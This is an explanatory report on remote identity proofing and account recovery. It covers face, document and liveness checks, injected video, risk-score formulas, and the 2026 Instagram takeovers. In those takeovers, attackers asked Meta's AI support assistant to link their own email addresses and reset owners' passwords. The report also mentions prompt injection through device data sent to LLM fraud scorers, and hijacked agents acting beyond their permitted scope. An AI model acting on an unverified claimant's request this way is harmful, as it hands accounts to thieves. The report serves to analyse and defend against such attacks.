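Sections 3.11 to 3.14 set no limit on the number of attempts. For face checks at login, Temoshok and colleagues allow ten consecutive failures if the system has adequate liveness detection, then require a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try, up to a total of 100. If each try independently had a 7 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 99.9 percent. At login, however, a biometric may be used only with a physical authenticator, so an attacker would also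 need Ines's phone or security key.

Someone recovering an account may have lost that authenticator. So although the NIST rules forbid using a face alone at login, they can allow a face comparison to be the main check in recovery if the service kept an image from the original proofing. A service that recovers accounts this way has good reason to allow far fewer than 100 tries and, as with recovery codes, to keep the count across sessions.

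Real attempts are rarely independent. If 7 percent of masks fool a system every time and the other 93 percent never do, an attacker who presents the same mask ten times still has a 7 percent chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the 52 percent chance that ten independent attempts at 7 percent each would give. Telling the claimant exactly which check failed helps an honest user correct a problem, but it also helps an attacker improve a forgery.

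The same problem arises between checks. Suppose a forged document passes inspection 10 percent of the time and a false face passes 7 percent of the time. If the checks were independent, both forgeries would pass 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.7 percent of the time, letting through 35 of the 5,000 attackers. But an attacker who controls the video stream can supply both the document and the face through it, so the two forgeries may pass or fail together. The combined rate could then be as high as 7 percent, or 350 attackers.

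Even 7 percent isn't a reliable ceiling in that case, because it applies to presentation attacks and not to injected video. The face comparison also loses its value if the attacker supplied both the licence photograph and the selfie, because a match then shows only that the two forgeries resemble each other. The service needs to compare them with something from outside the stream, such as the face image it stored when Ines first enrolled.

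### How commercial products performed

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested commercial products for each part of this process. Its latest test series, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, ran between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026). DHS set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure, and published vendors' results under code names. Some vendors, usually those with good results, have since identified themselves.

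#### Documents

Document inspection did worst. *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries to meet the minimum standard, four rejected too many genuine documents, and only one met both standards. The forgeries came from a collaboration with a DHS investigations laboratory.

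One system rejected only 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of forgeries, above NIST's limit. Another rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and accepted over 10 percent of forgeries, so a forged document was more than three times as likely to pass as a genuine one. Microblink, a vendor that claims success in the rally, says nearly half the systems did no better than chance.

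NIST took its 10 percent error limits from an earlier DHS demonstration. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes how DHS tested 12 systems on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake state identity cards. Accuracy depended on which state had issued the card and which phone took the picture. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10 percent but did not release detailed results.

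#### Faces

Face comparison did much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the rally used 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. Ten of the 16 systems met every minimum standard and five met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But three failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. Some systems had trouble before the comparison because they could not crop the face properly from the identity document.

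On the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common when the impostor and victim belonged to the same demographic group. Attackers can choose whose identity to steal, so the rate for these impostors is more relevant to security than the rate for random pairs. If a system just met NIST's limit and its false match rate rose by the same factor, it would accept 5.5 of the 5,000 attackers instead of 0.5. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable false match rates against same-group impostors.

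The false match rates that vendors report depend heavily on whose faces are compared. Paravision reports 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, or about one in 300,000. Shufti reports 50 in 250,000 comparisons between demographically similar people, or one in 5,000, and presents this as evidence of "strong impostor resistance". Shufti's test was harder, so the two rates don't show which product is better.

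#### Live people

Results for liveness detection fell between those for documents and faces. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 12 passive and six active systems. Eight of the passive systems met the minimum standard for admitting genuine users, but only one, from Paravision, met the standard for stopping attacks. It accepted 1.7 percent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users. Three of the six active systems met the standard for stopping attacks.

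One active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6 percent of genuine users, just over the 5 percent that DHS allowed. Identy.io claims this result as its own in a press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), and says it was the only one of 18 vendors to achieve it. Aware, another vendor, also reports zero successful attacks, but only for two classes of attack. Neither result means zero risk, because even an attack that succeeds 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of failing in all of 300 independent attempts.

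The active and passive scores also came from different kinds of tests. Identy.io explains that the active evaluation put real users through the full capture process, while the passive one ran software on samples DHS had already collected. Software that works well on good images may do worse when users have to take the pictures themselves.

Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on nine commercial passive systems in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took pictures on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. In two scenarios, one in office lighting and one in near darkness, a staff member guided about half of the volunteers. In a third, all the volunteers followed on-screen instructions in good light while an app took the picture automatically. The vendors had set their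 systems to reject 1 percent of genuine users.

Howard and colleagues found that seven of the nine systems wrongly rejected fewer than 3 percent of users on every phone with a guided picture in office light. Four did so with automatic capture and only one in low light. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66 percent of iPhone users and 4 percent of Samsung users. A statistical model of all the results predicted that a typical system would reject 1.4 percent of users in office light, 2.8 percent with automatic capture and 5.4 percent in low light.

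At these rates, moving from office light to low light would raise the number of wrongful rejections among the 995,000 owners from about 14,000 to 54,000. Howard and colleagues did not measure how many attacks the systems accepted, but they warn that a service facing thousands of complaints may loosen its settings, which would weaken detection in good light too.

In the earlier DHS demonstration, active systems wrongly rejected 9 percent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent of those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update. Ines, who is retired, may find it harder to turn her head in time with a moving shape on a screen than to pass the face comparison.

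Success also depends on the kind of attack. NIST evaluated 82 passive algorithms in 2023. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among extremely accurate leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that one vendor's error rate was close to zero for printed photographs and replayed images. But *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*, also from Biometric Update, reports that only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5 percent of genuine users in the test with realistic silicone masks. These results are three years old, but they show why a single figure for "liveness" means little without a description of the attacks.

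### Injected video

DHS's three tracks covered documents, face comparison and presentation attacks. A product could do well in all of them and still accept video that bypasses its camera. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), a presentation by the editor of the European standard on the subject, explains that attackers inject video to avoid two problems with holding a screen up to the camera: the best liveness systems easily recognize the screen, and filming it lowers the picture quality.

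Injection is also easier to repeat. A presentation attacker has to prepare an object and hold it in front of a camera each time. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics warn, in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, that an attacker who has found a way to inject data can do so in volume. The calculation for repeated attempts is therefore especially relevant to injection.

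Carta separates the method of injection from the forged material, and each calls for its own defence. A service can check the device for signs that someone has replaced or tampered with the camera, and it can check the video for signs of manipulation. A service that checks only the video may miss a convincing new forgery, and one that checks only the device may miss a new way of imitating a camera.

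#### Sensor checks and device attestation

Temoshok and colleagues require controls that increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the media, such as detecting a virtual camera, an emulated device or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed. They also require encrypted, authenticated channels for the data. An encrypted channel protects the video after it leaves the app, but it will also deliver intact any forgery introduced before that point.

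Device attestation is stronger evidence. The phone sends a digitally signed statement about its hardware and software, and the service checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. An attacker can't change the statement without invalidating the signature. Attestation can show that a recognized phone is running unmodified software, but it can't show who is holding the phone or what is in front of the lens. The service still needs liveness detection because an attacker can wear a mask in front of a genuine camera.

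NIST's rules on authenticating the sensor are stricter for login than for remote identity proofing. When a central server compares faces for a login, Temoshok and colleagues require the service to authenticate the sensor or device before it captures the face. For remote identity proofing, they only recommend authenticating the sensor or using attestation. A service that restores accounts through a face check would be wise to follow the login rule where users' devices allow it.

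Many webcams and built-in cameras remain unprotected. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider signed statements from the camera's firmware technically possible but unlikely to become compulsory soon. Refusing every device without attestation would shut out people with older phones or ordinary computers.

Researchers are also looking for signs of attack in how the phone moves. A person taking a selfie moves the phone slightly, and those movements should fit what happens during the capture. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) presents a public dataset of sensor readings from a commercial selfie process. The dataset includes stand-ins for attacks, such as readings from a stationary phone or readings shifted in time. The paper describes the work as an initial benchmark, not a complete test of injection, so the signal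 can supplement other checks but can't yet replace them.

#### Media analysis

Temoshok and colleagues also require services to analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. Developers must test automated detectors on both forged and genuine material, and record which forgeries they used and what share the detector missed. These results cover only forgeries available at the time of the test, so they don't predict how the detector will handle video from a generator released later.

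The guidelines set no maximum error rate for these detectors, and even a good one produces many false alarms when forgeries are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of forgeries and wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine videos. If the 5,000 hostile requests all contain forged video, it catches 4,750 and misses 250. It also flags 19,900 genuine users, so only about 19 percent of its alarms are correct. Temoshok and colleagues recommend manual review to catch such errors, but reviewers would have to check nearly 25,000 cases here, and a good deepfake may fool them as well.

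During a live video call, staff must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between their face and the camera. This forces a forger to respond in real time and may expose faults in the image. The protection depends on the weaknesses of current deepfake software, so the service has to keep testing whether the requests still work.

#### Testing resistance to injection

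Testing for injection is less mature than testing for presentation attacks. The European specification, CEN/TS 18099, appeared in November 2024. Carta describes a two-phase laboratory procedure in which testers find an attack that works and then try to reproduce it. They rate successful attacks using a common method and can test at a basic, substantial or high level. Carta cautions that no system is invulnerable.

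This procedure searches for weaknesses but doesn't estimate how often attackers will succeed. A certificate therefore provides no number comparable to NIST's 7 percent limit to use in the calculation for a million requests. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* makes clear that the procedure also leaves out presentation attacks, so a product needs tests for both injection and presentation attacks.

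European identity-proofing rules for trust services, such as electronic signatures, now require independent injection testing under CEN/TS 18099. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that iBeta, a testing laboratory, began offering such tests in June. An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is due in 2027, but ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still lists it as a working draft. Until common tests produce comparable public results, buyers have to rely heavily on private laboratory reports and vendors' claims.

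### Voice

Some telephone services recognize callers by comparing their voice with a stored recording. SP 800-63B-4 forbids this for authentication, with no exception for systems with a low error rate: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used."

Temoshok and colleagues don't give a separate reason for banning voice, but their general objections to biometrics apply to it. A biometric characteristic isn't a secret, and others can often obtain it without consent. If someone has published a video of themselves speaking, cloning software can use the recording to produce sentences they never said. Carta notes that injection attacks work against voice recognition too.

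The identity proofing volume counts voice patterns as biometrics but doesn't repeat the ban in its section on them. If a service used this gap to restore accounts by voice, recovery would be weaker than login. A support agent that talks with users by phone should therefore not treat a familiar voice as evidence of identity, however closely it matches a recording.

### Passport chips and digital wallets

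A service does not need to judge a picture of a document that carries cryptographic evidence. An electronic passport has a chip containing the holder's details and photograph, both digitally signed by the issuing government. Ines holds the passport against her phone, the app reads the chip, and the service checks the signature with the government's public key. The check fails if a forger has changed even one character of the signed data.

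NIST's 10 percent limits on document errors don't apply to this method, because the software doesn't have to decide whether a card looks genuine. The chip also supplies a government-signed digital portrait, so the service doesn't need to crop a face from a photograph of a plastic card. In the earlier DHS demonstration, 55 percent of the errors in matching selfies to documents arose at that step.

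A valid signature proves where the data came from, but not who is presenting it. Someone can copy signed data to another device, and the signature stays valid. Some chips prevent this by answering a fresh challenge from the service with a private key that never leaves the chip. A thief with the actual passport would still pass, so the service has to compare the claimant's face with the signed portrait. That comparison is still vulnerable to false matches, masks and injected video, although the attacker can no longer choose both images.

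The signature also remains valid after someone reports the passport stolen, so the service needs a separate way to check for cancelled documents. Some users have no passport, and some phones can't read the chip. If the service accepts a photo of a licence from those users, attackers can use that option too.

Digital wallets extend the same idea to a phone. The issuer signs a credential and ties it to a cryptographic key on the device. To present the credential, Ines unlocks the key. The service checks the issuer's signature and the phone's response to a fresh challenge, without inspecting any images. If the wallet lets her choose which details to share, she can reveal less than a photo of a licence would.

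The issuer, however, has to establish who Ines is before it puts the credential on her phone. Carta calls injection attacks during enrolment a major threat to the European Union's planned identity wallets. Cryptography reduces the number of times anyone has to judge an image, but if a deepfake gets through at enrolment, the wallet will give every later service a valid signature for the wrong person.

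Wallets are also of limited use in account recovery because they can be lost with the phone. When Ines lost her phone, she lost any wallet on it. The security of her pension account would then depend partly on how she restores the wallet to her new phone, as with a synchronized passkey. A passport kept at home is a better backup because it doesn't depend on the lost device.

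## Risk scores from device, location and behaviour

When Ines starts recovery on her replacement phone, the pension service receives information that she doesn't type in. Her internet address reveals her rough location and network provider. Her browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that gives its version and the phone's operating system. The service can also collect a device fingerprint, a combination of details such as screen dimensions and graphics hardware. If someone enters stolen credentials on a device whose fingerprint differs from the owner's, the service can demand a one-time code as well. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, likens this use of fingerprints to intrusion detection.

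A risk engine combines such signals into a risk score and uses it to choose an action. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) gave the first public evaluation of such an engine, using LinkedIn logins. The engine allows a login that scores below a lower threshold, refuses one that scores above an upper threshold, and asks for more proof, such as a code sent to the user's registered phone, when the score falls between the two.

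### The likelihood-ratio formula

The score compares how likely the signals would be if an attacker were logging in with how likely they would be if the owner were. For user *u*, Freeman and colleagues calculate

score = [ ∏ₖ p(A | xₖ) × p(xₖ) / p(xₖ | u, L) ] × p(u | A) / p(u | L)

where A stands for an attack and L for a legitimate login:

- xₖ is the value of one signal, such as a particular city, and ∏ₖ multiplies the results for all the signals;
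- p(A | xₖ) is the probability that a login with this value is an attack, estimated from a reputation system that rates internet addresses and browsers by past abuse;
- p(xₖ) is the share of all logins to the service that have this value;
- p(xₖ | u, L) is the share of this user's legitimate logins that have it;
- p(u | A) is the probability that an attack targets this user;
- p(u | L) is the share of all legitimate logins that belong to this user.

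A value that is common across the service but rare for the user raises the score. If the user has never logged in from a city, the formula would divide by zero, so the engine assigns a small probability to unseen values. It assigns a higher probability to a new address on a familiar network than to one in a new country.

Freeman and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the signals are independent of one another and that an attacker's signals do not depend on the victim. The second assumption is reasonable for an attacker trying a long list of leaked passwords, but false for one who has looked up where Ines lives.

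### An attacker who appears to be at home

Suppose a foreign city accounts for 1 percent of all traffic to the pension service and 0.1 percent of Ines's logins. Leaving the reputation and user terms aside, its contribution to her score is

0.01 / 0.001 = 10

Her home city accounts for 0.2 percent of all traffic and 90 percent of her logins, which gives

0.002 / 0.9 ≈ 0.002

An attacker who appears to be in Ines's home city instead of the foreign one therefore lowers the score by a factor of about 4,500, without showing any connection to her.

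The error is in the top half of the fraction. The formula uses a city's share of all traffic to estimate how often attackers appear there. If everyone who attacked Ines appeared in her home city, the correct ratio would be 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, and the match would offer no reassurance. Even if only one attacker in ten did so and the rest were spread like ordinary traffic, the ratio would be

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.002) / 0.9 ≈ 0.11

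which is about 50 times weaker as evidence for Ines than the formula suggests.

An unfamiliar city is still a good reason to ask for more proof, since an attacker gains nothing by looking foreign. But a signal that the claimant can choose must not stand in for proof. A service can build this into its rules:

evidence required = max(minimum for the account, evidence the risk score calls for)

Risk scores can then only add checks, never remove them. Location matching also played a part in the Instagram takeovers that the next section examines.

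### Results at LinkedIn and Telenor

Freeman and colleagues built their engine from six months of LinkedIn history, then scored about 300,000 legitimate logins and a set of known attacks from the following six months. The engine used only the internet address and the user-agent string. At a threshold that challenged 10 percent of legitimate logins, it caught 95 percent of an attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and 77 percent of other known account compromises. Flagging every login from a new country would have caught 99 percent of the botnet's attempts but less than 7 percent of the other compromises, because LinkedIn already checked for new countries and the attackers who got through were mostly those who logged in from a country the account had used before.

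The researchers also simulated attackers who knew their victims' passwords. The engine caught 99 percent of those who copied only the victim's country, and 74 percent of those who also copied the browser. Without the reputation ratings, it caught only 19 percent of the second group, not far above the 10 percent of legitimate logins that it also challenged. Most of the protection against careful imitators therefore came from knowing that an address had a bad record, and an attacker with a clean address would have been much less likely to be caught.

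Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested a simpler version of the formula that left out reputation ratings and treated every user as equally likely to be a target. They used data from the login service of the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor, collected between February 2020 and February 2021. The data covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, of which 12.5 million succeeded. The table gives results for users with 12 earlier logins, against attackers who all have the password.

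| Attacker | Attacks blocked | How often the typical owner faces an extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the login credentials | 99% | Every 6 logins |
| Also appears in the right country | 99% | Every 4 logins |
| Also imitates the location, device and browser | 99% | Every 4 logins |
| Replays of 87 confirmed takeovers | 78% | Every 6 logins |
| Replays of 87 confirmed takeovers | 90% | Every login |

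About 97 percent of the attacks that Wiefling and colleagues identified came from outside the victim's country, so even a simple risk engine stops most of them. Confirmed takeovers were much harder to stop. To block 90 percent of them, the service would have to challenge the typical account owner at every login, which it could do without a risk score.

People who log in rarely also face extra checks more often than the average user. With the engine set to block 99 percent of imitators, people who logged in daily faced an extra check at about one login in four, while those who logged in weekly or less faced one almost every time. The engine has very little history to compare when someone logs in only twice a year.

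Wiefling and colleagues found that the time a device takes to answer a message from the server helps indicate its location and is harder to fake than its internet address. An attacker who routes a connection through another country changes the apparent address but cannot shorten the time messages take to travel, so the attacker needs a device in the right area. In tests on phones, response time distinguished attackers from owners almost as well as the internet address did.

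### Stolen profiles and keys that cannot be copied

Some attackers buy the victim's signals. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) examines an invitation-only Russian market that offered profiles of more than 260,000 internet users. According to *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023), a later study of the same market, a profile contains passwords, the browser's fingerprint and its cookies, the small files by which websites recognise a returning browser. Malware on the victim's computer collects this data, and the buyer loads it into a browser that imitates the victim's.

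A stolen profile also violates the assumption that signals are independent. If three signals each multiply the risk score by 0.01, together they make the login look a million times safer, even though the attacker bought all three in a single purchase.

A cryptographic key held in the hardware of a known device resists this kind of copying. Like a passport chip, the device signs the service's challenge without releasing the key, so a stolen profile cannot include it. Freeman and colleagues call a signal phishable if an attacker can fake it after watching one successful login. Internet addresses and user-agent strings are phishable, while the time between logins is not but barely distinguishes attackers from owners. A device key resists phishing and also distinguishes attackers from owners well.

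Suppose Ines uses such a key for 90 percent of her logins, and one attacker in 1,000 has obtained her device and unlocked it. A valid signature then has a ratio of 0.001 / 0.9, or about 0.001. That is close to the ratio for her home city, but this one stays low even when attackers find out what the service checks. It would rise if malware could operate the key on Ines's device. The key on her lost phone can't help her recover her account, but one on her tablet would.

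### Risk scores in account recovery

Freeman and colleagues' formula assumes that the claimant has entered the correct password. In recovery there may be no password, so a service that uses the score there depends more heavily on it. Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, looked for risk scoring in recovery by trying to regain their own accounts at five services. They found it at Google, LinkedIn and Amazon but saw no sign of it at Dropbox or GOG, a games shop.

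Google's process, tested between October 2021 and March 2022, varied the most. On an account that used a phone number for two-factor login, a researcher with a known browser could enter a texted code, register a new email address and receive a password reset there 48 hours later. During the wait, Google warned the account's owner, who could stop the process. A researcher with an unknown browser could not use this route and needed access to both the phone and the email address already on the account.

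Google therefore accepted a familiar browser in place of access to the owner's email. It could recognise the browser by cookies from earlier sessions, which are better evidence than a matching city, but the markets that sell browser profiles also sell cookies. Much of the protection on this route came from the phone code and the 48-hour wait.

LinkedIn responded to a suspicious connection only with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. A human thief can solve one as easily as the account's owner can. The researchers had to solve it between one and five times, usually more often when they seemed to be on another continent. Büttner and colleagues rank a CAPTCHA as the weakest extra check, below questions about the account and well below an authenticator that the user has already set up.

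These tests observed the services from outside. Google's process sometimes changed from one day to the next even with the same account, browser and address, so it evidently used other signals. Amazon's behaviour varied between accounts in a way the researchers could not explain.

### Fraud checks in the NIST guidelines

If a service recovers an account by repeating identity proofing, section 3.2 of SP 800-63A-4 adds fraud checks to the document and face checks. The standard requires providers to look for warning signs, such as blocklisted internet addresses, in every remote channel, and to consult death records. It recommends several other checks. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how an honest user might fail a check.

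| Check | What the provider looks for | How Ines might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| SIM swap | A phone number that recently moved to a new user or device | She has just moved her number to the replacement phone |
| Account age | A phone or email account that is new or recently changed | She took out a new phone contract after the loss |
| Device fingerprint | A device involved in automated attacks or duplicate enrolments | She borrows a library computer that many people use |
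| Transaction patterns | An unusual location, internet address or rate of requests | She lost the phone abroad and keeps retrying from a hotel |
| Fraud records | Earlier fraud reports about the person, data or device | A thief has already misused her details |

The SIM swap check protects account recovery that relies on texted codes. If a criminal persuades the phone company to transfer Ines's number, the criminal receives every code sent to it. Her account still lists that number, so the criminal would pass a check of the code alone.

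People who use account recovery have often just had a change in circumstances. Someone who loses a phone may switch to a new device, SIM card and network at once. Customs also differ between places. Wiefling and colleagues point out that in rural Myanmar, staff in mobile phone shops set up online accounts for their customers. Many accounts are therefore created from one connection, which a risk engine designed elsewhere might mistake for an attack.

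In the earlier example of a million recovery requests, a risk engine with the LinkedIn rates would flag 10 percent of owners and 77 percent of attackers, or 99,500 owners and 3,850 attackers. Fewer than 4 percent of the flagged requests would come from attackers. Asking everyone flagged for another code would be reasonable, but refusing them outright would mostly block owners. Temoshok and colleagues require providers to offer a way to resolve a failed fraud check. They also recommend referring people who fail one in an unattended remote session to a trusted referee, who must then receive a summary of the failures.

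The guidelines apply the same one-way rule to personal questions as in the worked example. Providers may not use such questions to verify identity but may use them to manage fraud, where a wrong answer can raise doubt even though a right one proves nothing. However, a provider may use a fraud measure to compensate for a requirement it does not meet, provided that it documents the deviation and tells the services that rely on it. A provider could try to use this exception to justify accepting a low risk score as proof, and those services would have to decide whether to tolerate it.

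### AI agents that log in for users

People have begun to let AI agents browse websites for them, so a login with unfamiliar behaviour may come from an agent acting for the account owner. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that act through a user's browser as nearly impossible to distinguish from the user. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that services could still tell them apart by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, though the agents it tested did not try to hide by default. It cautions that these differences may not last, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during the study. Agents can also solve CAPTCHAs, which makes LinkedIn's extra check even less effective.

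Even when the service recognises an agent, it still has to work out whether Ines sent it. Blocking every agent would lock out hers. If the service accepts agents and hers runs on the vendor's servers, that environment becomes part of her normal pattern after a few logins, and an attacker who uses the same product then matches that part of the pattern too.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* discusses Web Bot Auth, an initiative that would let an agent authenticate itself to a website. This would identify the software but not necessarily the person behind it. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that authentication must also tie the agent cryptographically to the person or organisation it acts for. The service could then check whether Ines had authorised the agent instead of guessing from its mouse movements.

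Such a link would not reveal that someone had hijacked the agent. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) tested fraud detection on simulated payments by AI agents. The system caught every agent that exceeded its permitted scope, but only 72 percent of compromised agents, which may hold valid credentials. Ordinary code can check an action against a list of permissions, but a compromise has to be inferred from behaviour. Because the attacks were simulated, the figures are more useful for comparing how hard the attacks are to detect than for predicting how a real service would perform.

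### Language models as fraud scorers

Language models can also produce the risk score. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) asked models to rate financial transactions from 1 to 5 for fraud, and found that this usually worked better than asking for a yes or no. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On one dataset, switching to the five-point scale raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.79 in one comparison and lowered it from 0.49 to 0.31 in another. Because the form of the question can matter this much, a service has to test its exact set-up before choosing a threshold.

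*LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes giving a language model confirmed scam messages and company policies as reference material before it scores a case. It also proposes having a model judge answers to authentication questions by their meaning, so users need not remember the exact wording. This could help people with memory problems or limited command of the language, but it could also help attackers guess the answers to secret questions, which are already too easy to guess.

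A language model adds a further risk because the claimant's device supplies some of the data, which could contain a prompt injection. In Freeman and colleagues' formula, a strange user-agent string is a rare value that tends to raise the score, whereas a language model reads the string as text. A service can reduce this risk by converting the data into fixed categories, such as the browser's name, before passing it to the model.

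### When missed attacks become training data

A risk engine learns what is normal for Ines from logins that it believes were hers. Suppose she has logged in ten times from home when a thief gets in once from the foreign city in the worked example, and nobody notices. The engine records the login as legitimate, and the city's share of her history rises to 1 in 11. Its ratio falls from 10 to

0.01 / (1/11) = 0.11

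Once a thief's login is added to a user's history, later logins from the thief's city look less risky. Telenor's users logged in only 3.8 times each on average during the study, so a single false entry could distort their histories more than those of people who log in often.

Undetected takeovers also make an engine look better than it is. If an engine stops 60 of 100 takeover attempts and owners report ten of the 40 that succeed, the service knows of 70 attacks. It calculates a detection rate of 60 / 70, or 86 percent, when the true rate is 60 percent. If the service then retrains the engine on these records, the 30 unreported takeovers are labelled as genuine logins. The Telenor results have the same limitation, since the 87 confirmed takeovers were those the company's security team detected.

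Blocked attempts are also hard to label, because an owner who fails an extra check and gives up looks the same in the records as a thief whom the engine stopped. Freeman and colleagues did not count all of LinkedIn's blocked logins as attacks, because they had reason to believe that relatively few of them were takeover attempts.

Adding data about attacks can make a risk engine better or worse. When Wiefling and colleagues added counts of how often each signal value appeared in failed logins, the engine became worse at separating owners from every kind of attacker. Attackers probably used popular browsers, so the many owners who used them looked suspicious too. But LinkedIn's reputation ratings raised detection of compromised accounts from 60 to 77 percent, though they slightly lowered detection of the botnet.

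A service can keep a doubtful login out of the user's history until the user passes a check that does not depend on the risk score, such as signing a challenge with a device key. It can also require a stronger check for a small random sample of live requests with low risk scores. The failures in that sample give a rough upper limit on how many attackers the engine is letting through, since some failures will come from account owners who couldn't complete the check.

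## Two support agents that acted for the wrong person

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to use an email address they controlled. A few months earlier, a security company had disclosed a flaw in ServiceNow, software that many large organisations use to run their internal help desks. The flaw could have let an outsider pose as any employee and give orders to AI agents. Both systems relied on an email address to identify the person making a request.

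### Instagram, from launch to shutdown

Meta released the assistant widely in March 2026 in response to an old complaint. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reports that people who lost their accounts had long had no human support. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog's estimate that recovering a valuable account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that Meta promoted the assistant with the slogan "Solutions, not just suggestions".

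Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the tool involved High Touch Support. A locked-out user could ask it to send a password reset link to their email address.

The attackers who recorded their takeovers on video used this ordinary service. A claimant who appeared to be in the owner's region named the account and asked the assistant to link a new email address. The assistant sent a verification code to that address, the claimant returned it, and the assistant offered a button to choose a new password. TechCrunch's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (2026) confirmed that the code had reached the mailbox visible in the video. The attacker never needed the address Instagram already had on file. The returned code showed only that the claimant could read the new mailbox, as it did when the stranger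 gave Ines's pension service a new email address.

Reports of the last step differ. In the video, the assistant sent a code and then showed the reset button in the chat, whereas Meta describes a reset link sent to the outsider's address. It matters more to the victims whether the assistant also stored the new address on the account, as Krebs on Security reports, because an attacker could use a stored address to get back in after the owner had chosen a new password. Meta doesn't mention stored addresses in the Nebraska letter, but its *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated 12 June, advises users to look for recent changes to their email addresses and phone numbers.

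The attackers used some accounts for propaganda and sold others. The Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, began posting messages against President Trump. The account of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, carried pro-Iranian posts. Other victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) also lists the home security company SimpliSafe. Attackers also wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers behind the video claimed to have seized names worth more than half a million dollars.

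NDTV's *Hackers Trick Meta's AI To Infiltrate Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that one victim with a two-letter username complained of losing the account even though Instagram had verified its owner's identity. If the complaint is accurate, that verification didn't protect this user because the recovery route didn't depend on it.

Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, noticed that her password had changed and that attempts to reset it were continuing. She told Reuters it took 5 to 10 minutes to reinstate her account. The owner of the two-letter username described spending hours dealing with automated systems and broken help pages, and victims told 404 Media they could not take the problem to a person.

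Meta says it discovered the vulnerability on 31 May and that same day disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It then required a fresh authentication check on every account that might have been affected and told the owners to choose new passwords.

On 1 June, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone announced that the company had resolved the issue, which seems to have meant that the tool was off. Four days later, in the Nebraska letter, Meta said it had yet to repair the address check and would do so before relaunching the tool. By 12 June, it was telling users that it had fixed the bug.

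### How many accounts the attackers reached

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and dates the breach to 17 April. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) and The Decoder both reported the total as "at least" 20,225.

Meta's own description, however, suggests that 20,225 is a maximum for the group it counted. In the Nebraska letter, that group is users who meet three conditions: someone reset their password through the tool, they had not turned on two-factor authentication, and an outsider probably got into the account. Meta calls the Nebraska figure, 37 people, an "upper bound" because some of them may have been owners using the tool properly. SecurityWeek reports that Meta gave Maine the same warning about the total.

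Meta was uncertain because an owner and a thief could leave similar records, since each asked the tool for a reset, received one and logged in with a new password. After the attacks, Meta repeated to Isaac and Tan that its count of recovered accounts had risen 30 percent in 2025. A similar count for May 2026 could have included undetected takeovers as successful recoveries.

The maximum also does not cover every kind of harm. It leaves out anyone whose password an attacker changed but whose second factor then blocked the login. It counts people rather than accounts, so it does not reflect the connected Facebook and Threads accounts that an intruder may have reached through one Instagram account. The data intruders could reach included private messages, dates of birth and contact details. Meta wrote that it did not know what, if anything, they had looked at.

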